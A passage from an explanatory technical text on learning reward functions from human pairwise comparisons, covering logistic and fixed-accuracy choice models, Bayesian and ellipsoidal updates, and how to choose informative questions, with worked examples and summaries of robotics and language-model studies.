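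In the two-route example, this overconfidence does little harm, because a learner that confuses 0.69 with 0.71 misjudges the delay by only 12 seconds. It matters more if the learner uses the posterior to decide when to stop asking, or if a planner relies on it to cover the worst case. The general form of Wilde and colleagues' update lets accuracy vary between pairs of routes, which would remove the problem if the learner knew how accuracy depends on the gap.

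## The logistic choice model

If people err mostly on near-ties, a learner should give an answer more weight when the reward gap is large. The logistic choice model does this with one extra parameter, the rationality coefficient β. It is also called the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. For linear rewards, it is easier to fit than the fixed-accuracy model, but it performs poorly when people give false answers at large gaps.

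### Choices with random errors

The logistic curve follows from a simple account of choice. Each time a person looks at an option, they judge its reward with a random error, and they pick whichever option seems better at that moment. They therefore pick A when

R(A) + ε_A > R(B) + ε_B

or, rearranged, when ε_B − ε_A is smaller than the reward gap. The probability of picking A is the probability that the difference between two random errors falls below the gap, so the distribution of the errors determines the shape of the curve.

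Sauré and Vielma, in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, follow a common practice in market research and give the errors a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. If its scale is 1/β, an error falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−βx)). The logistic curve then takes three steps:

1. Suppose the error for A is x. The person picks A if the error for B is below gap + x, which has probability exp(−exp(−β(gap + x))).
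2. Average this over x, using the Gumbel density β exp(−βx) exp(−exp(−βx)).
3. Substitute u = exp(−βx). The average becomes the integral of exp(−u(1 + exp(−β × gap))) over u from 0 to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)).

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) obtains the same curve for language models from a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, which corresponds to β = 1. In the two-route example with β = 10, the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 0.18, or a little under two minutes of delay.

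Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927 with normally distributed errors. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) treats the two models together because both depend only on the gap. When the normal curve is stretched to fit the logistic one as closely as possible, the two never differ by more than one percentage point, but their relative difference grows in the tails. At a gap of 0.5, the logistic model with β = 10 predicts 0.7% errors and the matching normal model predicts 0.2%. At a gap of 1, the predictions are about one error in 22,000 and one in 500 million. Neither model allows for lapses on easy questions, where the normal model underestimates errors more.

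### Likelihood, loss and gradient

Let ψⱼ again be the features of the option the person chose in question j minus those of the option they rejected. The model gives that answer the probability

pⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · ψⱼ))

The likelihood of all the answers is the product of these probabilities. Its negative logarithm is the loss that a learner minimises:

loss(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−β w · ψⱼ))

The logistic loss is almost zero when an answer agrees with w by a wide gap, and approximately βg when the answer contradicts w by a wide gap g. It therefore resembles a smooth version of the slack penalty, which also grows in proportion to the size of a contradiction.

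The gradient of the loss is

−β Σ (1 − pⱼ) ψⱼ

A gradient descent step therefore moves the weights in the direction of each ψⱼ in proportion to 1 − pⱼ, the probability that the model gave to the opposite answer. An answer to which the model gave 99% probability has almost no effect. An answer with probability near zero has nearly the full effect, which is still finite.

### Why one peak makes the model practical

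Differentiating again gives the matrix

β² Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ψⱼψⱼᵀ

No term in this sum is negative in any direction, so the loss is convex and the log-likelihood is concave. A downhill search therefore can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global, and if the feature differences span the feature space, there is at most one minimum. Minimum disagreement, by contrast, is NP-hard. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, point out that the model is a special case of logistic regression, so ordinary statistical software can fit it.

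Concavity also helps when estimating the whole posterior. If the logarithm of the prior is concave too, the posterior has a single peak, and a random walk can explore it without getting trapped far from the bulk of the probability. A uniform prior over a ball and a normal prior both meet this condition. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) instead builds the prior from a person's demonstrations. The logarithm of this prior is linear in w, so the posterior still has a single peak after the comparisons are added.

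Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use the same method to personalise language models. They start with 16 to 29 specialist models per task, each trained to score well on one measure of quality, such as a feature of a good story. They use a user's comparisons to sample a posterior over the weights of these measures, then blend the specialists according to the average weights. After giving 100 comparisons each, simulated users chose the personalised blend over an equally weighted one in 64–92% of decided cases, depending on the task.

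Their posterior was also nearly calibrated. When simulated answers followed the model and its prior exactly, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after only 10 comparisons. This checks the calculation, but not whether people's choices follow the logistic curve. The method also rescales every feature difference so that its largest entry is 1, which discards some information about how close a pair was. The prior favours weights concentrated on a few measures, so its logarithm isn't concave and the posterior is no longer guaranteed to have a single peak.

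The guarantee also fails for neural reward models. Their loss is convex in the reward gaps, but the gaps are not linear in the network's parameters.

### A likelihood that is flat on the preferred side

Sadigh and colleagues used a simplified curve in their 2017 work on driving. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, state it as a replacement for the logistic likelihood that makes sampling faster. With β written in, a weight's probability is multiplied by

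min(1, exp(β × gap))

where the gap is the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. Every weight on the preferred side keeps its full probability, as under a hard constraint. On the other side, the factor decays exponentially with the size of the contradiction. With β = 10, it is 0.37 for a contradiction of 0.1, 0.14 for 0.2 and 0.007 for 0.5. The fixed-accuracy model would apply the same factor to all three.

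This function isn't strictly a probability, because its values for the two answers to a question add up to more than 1. It is never more than twice the logistic value, and the two differ most at a tie. Its logarithm is minus β times the slack with a margin of zero, so under a uniform prior the most probable weights are those with the least total slack.

Bıyık says a standard random-walk sampler works efficiently with this curve because the curve's logarithm is concave. The logistic curve's logarithm is also concave, so the advantage over the logistic curve is speed rather than a better shape. Bıyık and Sadigh draw 1,000 samples of w with this sampler and use them to pick questions that remove as much of the remaining probability as possible.

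A likelihood that is flat above the threshold discards some information. After the answer "quiet at 0.6", the relative probability of w = 0.61 and w = 1 stays the same. Under the logistic model, that answer has a probability of 0.52 if w = 0.61 and 0.98 if w = 1, so it shifts the odds towards w = 1.

### Two small errors instead of one larger one

With β = 10 and the true weight of 0.7, the false answer in the two-route example ("fast" at t = 0.5) has a probability of 12%. The table shows the probability of each answer under three candidate weights.

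| Answer | w = 0.44 | w = 0.57 | w = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast at 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| quiet at 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| quiet at 0.375 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| quiet at 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| fast at 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| All five together | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.061 |

The posterior has one peak, near w = 0.57. If that were the person's weight, two of the answers would be errors, at t = 0.5 and t = 0.6, but both at gaps of less than 0.1, where errors are common. With the true weight, w = 0.7, only one answer is an error, at a gap of 0.2. Under the logistic model, the two small errors are more likely than the single larger one, and 0.57 is 1.8 times as probable as 0.7.

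The fixed-accuracy model favours the intervals on either side of this peak. The next table compares the posteriors from a uniform prior. The last column uses the flat-sided curve.

| Weight w | Fixed accuracy, p = 0.9 | Logistic, β = 10 | Flat-sided, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 3.7% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 33.3% | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 3.0% | 31.4% | 35.9% |
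| 0.6 to 0.8 | 53.3% | 37.2% | 31.1% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 5.9% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

Given the same answers, one model assigns 3% to the interval from 0.5 to 0.6 and the other assigns 31%. The flat-sided curve has a plateau there instead of a peak, because the total slack is the same across the interval.

The logistic posterior has an average of 0.575, which would make the robot underestimate the acceptable delay by a little over a minute. But the posterior does not rule out the true weight, since 90% of its probability lies between about 0.375 and 0.78. One more true answer, "quiet" at t = 0.55, moves the peak to 0.62.

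A lapse distorts the estimate more. Suppose the person had instead chosen the fast route at t = 0.1, where the gap is 0.6. With the other four answers alone, the logistic peak is at 0.71. Adding the lapse moves it to 0.50, because a contradiction of 0.6 is so improbable under the model that several moderate contradictions become the better explanation. The fixed-accuracy model would still give the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 the highest probability. Raising the floor of the logistic curve by a few percentage points would limit this distortion, but the log-likelihood would no longer be concave.

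### What errors reveal about the size of a gap

Someone who never errs gives the same answer each time they see a question, so repeating it teaches the learner nothing. With a less consistent person, the frequency of each answer depends on the size of the gap. If they pick the better option a share f of the time, turning the logistic formula round gives

β × gap = ln(f / (1 − f))

The left side is the scaled gap. It is 1 if the person picks the better option 73% of the time, 2 at 88% and 3 at 95%.

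Suppose someone picks text A over text B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. According to the model, the reward gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. The model also predicts that this person will pick A over C 95% of the time, a prediction that researchers could test. Someone with the same ranking who never made errors would answer all three questions the same way every time, whether B was almost as good as A or almost as bad as C.

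The sizes of the reward gaps matter when a decision involves chance. If a system can produce either B for certain or A and C with equal probability, the ranking alone doesn't determine which is better. If the scaled gap is 1 between A and B and 2 between B and C, the gamble averages 1.5 units below A, so B is the better choice. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a preference model as identifiable if unlimited answers to every possible question are enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour. For a fixed list of options, noisy answers can be enough to recover such a reward when error-free answers are not.

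In the two-route example, error-free answers are enough to determine w. The robot can vary the delay until the person's choice changes, and the delay at that point is w. This method doesn't work for comparing texts, because nobody can adjust the quality of a text that finely.

Large gaps are hard to measure in this way because they rarely produce errors. With 100 repetitions, a frequency of 73% gives an estimated scaled gap of 1, with a standard error of 0.23. The estimate is 3.9 if the person makes two errors in 100 answers, 4.6 if they make one, and infinite if they make none.

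### Scale, and data without errors

β and w enter the likelihood only as a product, so doubling the weights and halving β changes nothing. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether a person cares a lot about the features or simply answers consistently. For the same reason, larger fitted weights for one person than for another may only mean that the first made fewer errors.

A learner has to fix the scale by convention. Shen and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, and estimate the equivalent of β separately. If they had set β to 1, their rescaled features would have limited every choice probability to between 27% and 73%. Bıyık and Sadigh effectively set β to 1 and limit the length of w to at most 1. Under the logistic model, a shorter w describes a less consistent person, though its length would not matter if answers were error-free. The two-route example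 doesn't need such a convention because the coefficient on the delay t is known, so data could in principle determine both w and β.

When answers conflict, the logistic model differs from hard constraints even if β is so large that the curve is almost a step. The strict learner's set is empty, but the logistic posterior concentrates where the total contradiction is smallest, which for the five answers is the interval from 0.5 to 0.6. At β = 100, the true weight of 0.7 is about 22,000 times less probable than 0.55. Overestimating a person's consistency can therefore produce a narrow posterior in the wrong place. The fixed-accuracy model is safer in this respect because it keeps both single-error explanations even when p is close to 1.

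When the answers don't conflict, the likelihood may have no maximum. If some weights w agree with every answer, then 2w makes every answer more probable, and 10w more probable still, so the fitted weights grow without limit. Glickman gives the example of a player who beats another five times in a row. The best-fitting probability of winning is exactly 1, which requires an infinite difference in skill, but five wins are too little evidence for that certainty.

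When every item has its own score, as in a league table, a finite fit exists if and only if every way of splitting the items into two groups leaves each group with at least one win against the other. This condition dates from 1957. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that a single unbeaten item violates it. Plain logistic fitting therefore fails on error-free data, which suit a strict learner best. When the condition holds, *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the scores are determined up to an added constant.

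The usual remedy is regularisation. Ridge regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weights, which gives the same best fit as a normal prior centred on zero. Glickman proposes two alternatives that are easier to interpret. The first adds a fraction δ of a win and of a loss for each player in every pair. With δ = 0.5, a single win gives an estimated probability of 75%. Five straight wins give 92%, which corresponds to a scaled gap of 2.4 instead of infinity. The second gives each player a fractional win and loss against an imaginary opponent of fixed strength, which also fixes the zero point of the scale. On the 2,430 games of the 2025 baseball season, both could closely reproduce the ridge estimates.

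### Linear programming and logistic fitting in one study

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) learn reward weights under both assumptions in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Their method is meant for tasks where trying out behaviour is costly or dangerous: setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a diabetic and controlling cars on a motorway. Language models first propose a short list of features for the task. The method then presents pairs of imagined outcomes for a person to compare. Each outcome is a set of feature totals, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown, so no simulation is needed to produce it.

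For error-free answers, a linear program finds weights between −1 and 1 that give every preferred outcome a reward at least 0.0001 higher than the rejected one. These are hard constraints, and the program returns one of the possibly many sets of weights that satisfy them. For noisy answers, the study fits linear weights by minimising the logistic loss without regularisation, and keeps the best result from five random starting points. Since the loss is convex, one starting point should have been enough.

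A program generated the noisy answers using the logistic model, with rewards scaled so that it chose the better of two test trajectories with an average probability of 0.9. The researchers ranked 500 trajectories by the learned reward and scored how well this ranking matched the true one. A score of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. With 2,000 noisy comparisons, the logistic fit scored 0.73 and 0.94 on two versions of the pandemic task and 0.74 and 0.71 on two versions of the insulin task. On one version of the traffic task, it scored 0.90, the same as the linear program with 1,000 error-free comparisons.

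The study shows that each method works with the kind of answers it assumes, but not how well the linear program would work with the noisy answers. The twofold difference in the number of comparisons was part of the design, so it doesn't measure how many extra comparisons noise requires.

The study also uses the linear program when a language model labels the comparisons from a written description of the goals. Each label is the majority of three replies, which removes some random errors. The learner searches for questions on which the remaining feasible weights disagree, so, as with bisection, a wrong label may go undetected. With a realistic description, the learned rewards scored 0.85 and 0.89 on the insulin task, but on one traffic reward they did worse than a reward function written directly by a language model.

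### Ellipsoids instead of polyhedra

The fixed-accuracy version of the polyhedral method gives up the simple geometry of the strict one. Sauré and Vielma recover it for the logistic model by approximating the posterior with a normal distribution, whose regions of high probability are ellipsoids. The update works as follows:

1. Describe the weights by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which sets the lengths and directions of the ellipsoid's axes.
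2. Work out the distribution of the reward gap before the answer. It is normal, with mean μ · ψ and variance v² = ψᵀΣψ.
3. Multiply this distribution by the logistic curve for the person's answer and compute the new mean and variance of the gap. Only the gap matters to the likelihood, so this is a one-dimensional calculation however many features there are.
4. Convert the results back into a new μ and Σ, and treat the posterior as normal when the next answer arrives.

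If a and b are the new mean and variance of the gap, measured in standard deviations from its old mean, the last step is

μ → μ + a Σψ / v

Σ → Σ − (1 − b) Σψψᵀ Σ / v²

The ellipsoid moves along one direction, towards the preferred side, and contracts along that direction only.

In the two-route example, the ellipsoid is an interval. Suppose the learner starts with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, as in the uniform prior. The false first answer moves the mean to 0.30 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.21. The true weight of 0.7 is then slightly less than two standard deviations away, so it remains plausible. After all five answers, the mean is within 0.01 of the exact average of 0.575, and the standard deviation is about 0.11, compared with the exact value of 0.12.

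Sauré and Vielma compared the method with three others on simulated consumers whose tastes depended on 12 features, with 100 consumers in each condition. All four methods started from the same ellipsoid. The robust method, from Bertsimas and O'Hair, allows for a limited share of false answers. The table shows the error in the estimated weights after 16 questions (lower is better).

| Respondents | Ellipsoidal | Strict polyhedral | Fixed accuracy | Robust |
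|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, similar tastes | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Inaccurate, varied tastes | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| Accurate, similar tastes | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Accurate, varied tastes | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

The ellipsoidal method had the lowest error in every condition, and it predicted 82–89% of choices in new questions, compared with 66–84% for the other methods. When respondents were inaccurate and had similar tastes, the fixed-accuracy method's error rose from 0.91 after four questions to 1.00 after sixteen. The ellipsoidal method chose each question in less than 0.3 seconds on average, because the expected size of the next ellipsoid depends only on the mean and variance of the gap.

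Some of this advantage comes from the set-up, because the simulated consumers followed the logistic model and the starting ellipsoid matched the population from which the researchers drew them. The advantage persisted when they moved the starting ellipsoid's centre away from the population's true average, but they did not test a different pattern of errors. The methods differ both in how they choose questions and in how they handle errors. The final estimator can't explain the whole result, since the ellipsoidal questions still did best when the researchers used the same Bayesian estimator on every method's answers. For predicting market shares, the ellipsoidal method was usually no better than the others and often worse.

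In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) extend the idea to neural reward models. A covariance matrix for all of a network's parameters would be far too large, so they search only a small number of directions in parameter space, taken from the path of an initial training run. They keep a normal distribution over positions along these directions and update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a method from navigation and robotics that replaces the logistic curve with a straight-line approximation around the current estimate. On simulated control tasks, their method needed as few comparisons as the Bayesian alternatives they tested, or fewer, and ran much faster.

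With linear rewards and logistic errors, the exact posterior has one peak, as a normal distribution always does, so the approximation has the right basic shape. If a neural network represents the reward, very different rewards can fit the same answers, and the posterior can have several peaks. The filter's normal distribution then either covers one of them or spreads its probability over the region between them.

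## How much one comparison tells, and which questions to ask

Whichever likelihood the learner uses, it loses information when the person gives a false answer. How much it loses depends on the person's accuracy and on the question.

### Bits per answer

The information gain from a question equals the learner's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew the weights. Suppose the learner gives each half-space a probability of one half. It then has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Under the fixed-accuracy model, knowing the weights would reveal the better option but not whether the person is about to err, which leaves an uncertainty of

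h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is the binary entropy of p, and the answer gives 1 − h(p) bits. With error-free answers, five bisections narrow the acceptable delay in the two-route example from a ten-minute range to 19 seconds. The last column shows how many answers a less accurate person would have to give to provide the same information.

| Accuracy p | Bits per answer | Answers per error-free answer | Answers to match five bisections |
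|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 3.6 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 8.4 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 34 | 172 |

These multiples are a best case, because they assume every question splits the learner's belief evenly. If 90% of the belief already lies on one side, an answer from someone who is right 90% of the time gives 0.21 bits instead of 0.53.

No likelihood can recover the information lost to the person's errors. A likelihood that reflects the person's actual error rate only keeps the learner from becoming more confident than the answers justify. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and every question splits the learner's belief evenly between the two answers. If the learner assumes an accuracy of p̂, a correct answer multiplies the probability of the true weight by 2p̂ and a wrong one multiplies it by 2(1 − p̂). The table shows the average change in the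 base-2 logarithm of that probability.

| Assumed accuracy | Average change per answer (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.15 |
| 0.7 | +0.24 |
| 0.8 | +0.28 |
| 0.9 | +0.21 |
| 0.99 | −0.34 |
| 1 | the first false answer eliminates the true weight |

The learner does best when it assumes the right accuracy, which lets it gain all 0.28 bits that each answer contains. If it assumes an accuracy of 0.99, it becomes more confident but, on average, assigns less probability to the true weight. Assuming too low an accuracy makes it learn more slowly than it could. With a person who never errs, a learner that assumes 0.8 gains 0.68 bits per answer instead of 1.

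### Diminishing returns near a tie

Under the logistic model, an answer gives less information as the learner narrows down the true weight. The next table again uses the two routes, with the learner's belief uniform over the remaining range and the robot offering a detour at the midpoint of that range.

| Width of remaining range | Bits, logistic with β = 10 | Bits, fixed accuracy with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
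| 10 minutes | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 5 minutes | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 2 minutes | 0.056 | 0.53 |
| 1 minute | 0.015 | 0.53 |

The models agree on the first question because most weights in the range are far from its midpoint, and the logistic model predicts few errors for those weights. When only one minute of the range remains, the answer is close to a coin toss whichever weight is true.

For a learner that already knows roughly where w lies, statisticians use a related measure called Fisher information. It describes how strongly the probability of an answer responds to a small change in the weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the formula for linear rewards and logistic errors, which is the same matrix that makes the logistic loss convex. One comparison contributes

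β² P(1 − P) ψψᵀ

where P is the probability of picking A and ψ is the feature difference. Contributions from separate answers add up, and the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights.

In the two-route example, w is the only unknown, so the formula reduces to β²P(1 − P). With β = 10, this equals 25 at a tie, 10.5 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.66 at a gap of 0.5. One question at a tie gives about as much information as 38 questions at a gap of 0.5. This is consistent with the tiny number of bits in the last row of the table, because a learner that has already narrowed the range to one minute has little left to learn.

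After n answers at a tie, the standard error of the estimate is 0.2/√n, which is 24 seconds for 25 answers and 12 seconds for 100. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, whereas with an error-free person it takes only one more. This difference doesn't appear in the fixed-accuracy model, where the person's mistakes only multiply the number of questions by a constant.

A bound from Canal, Massimino and colleagues, in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, has the same pattern. Their learner looks for a person's ideal point among items described by d features, and people usually choose the item closer to that point. To bring a measure of the posterior variance below ε, the learner needs at most on the order of

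d log(1/ε) + d² log(1/ε) / (εk²)

questions on average, where k is a lower limit on the signal-to-noise ratio of the questions. No method can do better than the first term. The second term comes from the noise, and it dominates when the learner wants a precise answer. Because ε is a variance, halving the error makes 1/ε four times as large.

The learner in this proof chooses questions whose two answers are equally likely and whose options differ along the direction in which the weights are most uncertain. In simulated searches through a collection of foods, this rule did about as well as maximising information gain directly. It also beat two earlier methods that do not model random errors, even when the simulated errors followed a normal distribution and the learner assumed a logistic one.

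### Informative and uninformative ties

Two options can tie because their differences cancel out or because they hardly differ. The factor P(1 − P) is the same in both cases, but ψψᵀ is not.

Suppose a person's weights are 0.4 for speed and 0.8 for clearance. Two drives with a feature difference of (2, −1) tie, because the extra speed exactly makes up for the lost clearance. Two drives with a difference of (0.02, −0.01) also tie, but comparing them gives 10,000 times less Fisher information. With β = 10, this person would pick the faster drive 50% of the time in either pair. Someone whose weight for speed is 0.5 instead would pick it 88% of the time in the first pair but 50.5% of the time in the second, so an answer about the second pair barely helps distinguish the two people.

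At the other extreme, a pair with a large, predictable gap also gives little information. Shen and colleagues compare it to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. They therefore choose the batch of comparisons that maximizes the determinant of the total Fisher information, which is called D-optimal design. The determinant is larger when the feature differences are large and span many directions, and when the outcomes are uncertain. For a neural reward model, they use the inputs to the last layer as the features.

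They tested this rule and seven alternatives with three language models and two public datasets of prompts, using an existing reward model in place of human annotators. D-optimal design and a variant that also counts earlier answers ranked new responses most accurately, and their results varied least between runs. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain predictions, without looking at the features, did worse, but it improved the most when the researchers also allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts. This may be because equally good answers to the same prompt are often nearly identical, while those to different prompts rarely are.

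### Volume removal and information gain

Much of the early robotics work, including that of Sadigh and colleagues, used volume removal to choose questions. This method selects the question with the largest expected fall in the total probability of the weights before rescaling. If the likelihood gives the two possible answers probabilities that add up to 1, the method can favour questions whose options are indistinguishable.

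Let P̄ be the probability that the person picks A, averaged over the learner's current belief. If they do pick A, multiplying by the likelihood leaves a total of P̄ and removes 1 − P̄. If they pick B, it removes P̄. The expected removal is therefore

P̄(1 − P̄) + (1 − P̄)P̄ = 2P̄(1 − P̄)

This reaches its maximum of one half when P̄ = 0.5. A comparison between two identical options reaches this maximum, because every possible w gives each answer a probability of one half. Either answer then halves the probability of every w, which counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling restores the original belief, so the learner learns nothing.

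Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that identical options maximise the volume removal objective, however many options there are. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for a question usually stops at some other local optimum. The flat-sided curve from the earlier driving work doesn't have this flaw. Identical options have a gap of zero, where the curve leaves every weight at full probability whichever answer the person gives, so they remove nothing.

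Their alternative is to maximise information gain, written as

H(answer) − average of H(answer given w)

where H is the uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights the robot still considers possible. For identical options, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. Suppose instead that the robot gives w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 equal probability and offers a detour of t = 0.5. The first term is again 1 bit, but with β = 10 either kind of person would answer correctly 88% of the time. The second term is 0.53 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.47. Volume removal gives both questions the same score.

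Under the fixed-accuracy model, the person's uncertainty is h(p) for every question that separates the options, so the best question under both rules is the one closest to an even split. The choice of rule matters only when errors depend on the gap between the options.

A similar rule chooses the question for which the predicted probability P has the highest variance across plausible weights. This variance equals P̄(1 − P̄) minus the average of P(1 − P), so it also subtracts the uncertainty that comes from the person. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses this variance to choose questions for training a language model. Its reward model has 100 small networks that share one language model and whose predictions differ where data are scarce. For each prompt, the language model generates 16 responses, and the learner selects for comparison the pair on which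 the 100 predictions vary most.

One of their prompts asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and we would learn almost nothing about what makes an answer good from a choice between them. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

With this method, a model with nine billion parameters needed fewer than 20,000 simulated choices to match conventional training on 200,000. Better questions account for only part of that gain, because the method also updates the language model continuously, which beat conventional training even with random pairs. The simulated choices exactly followed the logistic model that the learner used as its likelihood. The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold gain at a million choices is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

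### The easy-questions study

A question can split the robot's belief evenly and still be easy for the person. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot learning how fast it should move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal might lead it to offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, which look the same. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 would split the range at the same point, and most people could answer with confidence.

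The researchers tested both rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with a robot arm. In each task, 100 simulated people answered according to the logistic model. Some runs added an "about equal" option, which a simulated person facing an exact tie has a 46% chance of picking. The table shows the average number of wrong answers per person.

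| Task | Volume removal | Information gain | Volume removal, with "about equal" | Information gain, with "about equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Reaching | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Information gain also recovered the weights faster in all four tasks, with or without the extra option. It reduced wrong answers most in the early questions, where they do the most harm. But random questions produced only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did, so the table is stronger evidence that volume-removal questions are hard to answer than that information-gain questions are easy.

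In a user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the driving and tossing tasks, they were also less likely to report that they couldn't tell the options apart when the questions came from information gain. They then watched the behaviour that each learned reward produced in these two tasks, and significantly preferred the behaviour from the reward learned with information gain.

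The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. If each question carries a penalty in bits, the robot stops once no question's expected gain exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for their model, because a question is never expected to become more informative after other answers. In the two-route example, with a penalty of 0.1 bits and β = 10, the robot would stop when the remaining range was a little under three minutes wide. A robot that assumed a fixed accuracy of 0.9 would never stop, because it would expect 0.53 bits from every bisection.

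### Sliders

Another way to get more information is to ask for a richer answer. In the 2021 slider study by Wilde and colleagues, a person compares two trajectories by placing a slider anywhere between −1, a strong preference for one, and 1, a strong preference for the other. Without noise, the position would be

s = reward gap / (α × largest possible gap)

cut off at −1 and 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily a person pushes the slider to the end.

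An error-free slider position strictly between the ends fixes the size of the gap as well as its sign. The weights consistent with it then lie on a surface instead of filling a half-space, and the feasible set is never larger than the one from a plain choice. Treating real slider answers as exact equations would be even more fragile than treating choices as strict constraints, because the slightest error in the position makes the equation false. The researchers therefore add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to s and round the result to the nearest mark on the slider.

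With marks every 0.1, the slider has 21 positions and could convey up to 4.4 bits without noise. If all noise-free positions are equally likely, a slider answer gives about 2.3 bits at σ = 0.1, compared with 0.87 for a two-way choice with the same noise. At σ = 0.35, the slider gives about 0.9 bits and the choice gives 0.55. The 0.35 figure comes from a pilot with three people, so the smaller advantage is probably more realistic.

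The main simulation used σ = 0.1 and a driving task with ten features. The table shows the alignment between estimated and true weights, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The choices included an "about equal" option. Maximum regret picks pairs in which each trajectory would be best for one plausible person and bad for another.

| How the learner chose questions | Slider, 10 answers | Choice, 10 answers | Slider, 20 answers | Choice, 20 answers |
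|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Maximum regret | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Random | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

When the learner used information gain, ten slider answers did about as well as twenty choices. With ten answers, random slider questions did as well as carefully selected choices. The robot's behaviour improved much less than the estimated weights, because after twenty choices using information gain it was already earning 98% of the best possible reward. Every method did worse with σ = 0.3, but the slider stayed ahead.

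Two user studies, with 18 and 14 people, tested the slider on a robot arm that serves a drink. Each person answered ten questions per method and then ten more that the researchers held back to test the predictions. In the second study, where both methods used information gain, the log-likelihood of the held-back answers was −28.8 after slider questions and −46.0 after choices. Part of this difference could arise because slider answers show how a person uses the slider, which helps to predict other slider answers. The researchers repeated the analysis on data from the first study, testing on a mixture of slider answers and choices, and the slider still led to better predictions.

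However, people didn't notice much benefit. They rated how well the robot's final behaviour fitted their preferences at 4.5 out of 5 after slider questions and 4.2 after choices, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first study, which used random questions, they rated the behaviour slightly higher after choices. People found choices easier to answer in both studies (4.5 against 3.8, and 4.6 against 3.6), and they did not find the slider significantly more expressive.

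### When enough comparisons suffice

The goal of learning from comparisons may be to predict which option a person prefers in new pairs, or to estimate the weights in the person's utility function. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study when each goal is achievable with a reasonable number of answers. They distinguish passive learning, in which the learner does not control the pairs, from active learning, in which the learner constructs them.

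| Setting | Predicting preferences | Recovering the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, no errors | always efficient | impossible for some sources of pairs |
| Passive, logistic errors | inefficient for some sources of pairs | efficient if the pairs vary in every direction |
| Active, no errors | efficient | efficient |
| Active, logistic errors | efficient under conditions on the errors | efficient, by repeating questions |

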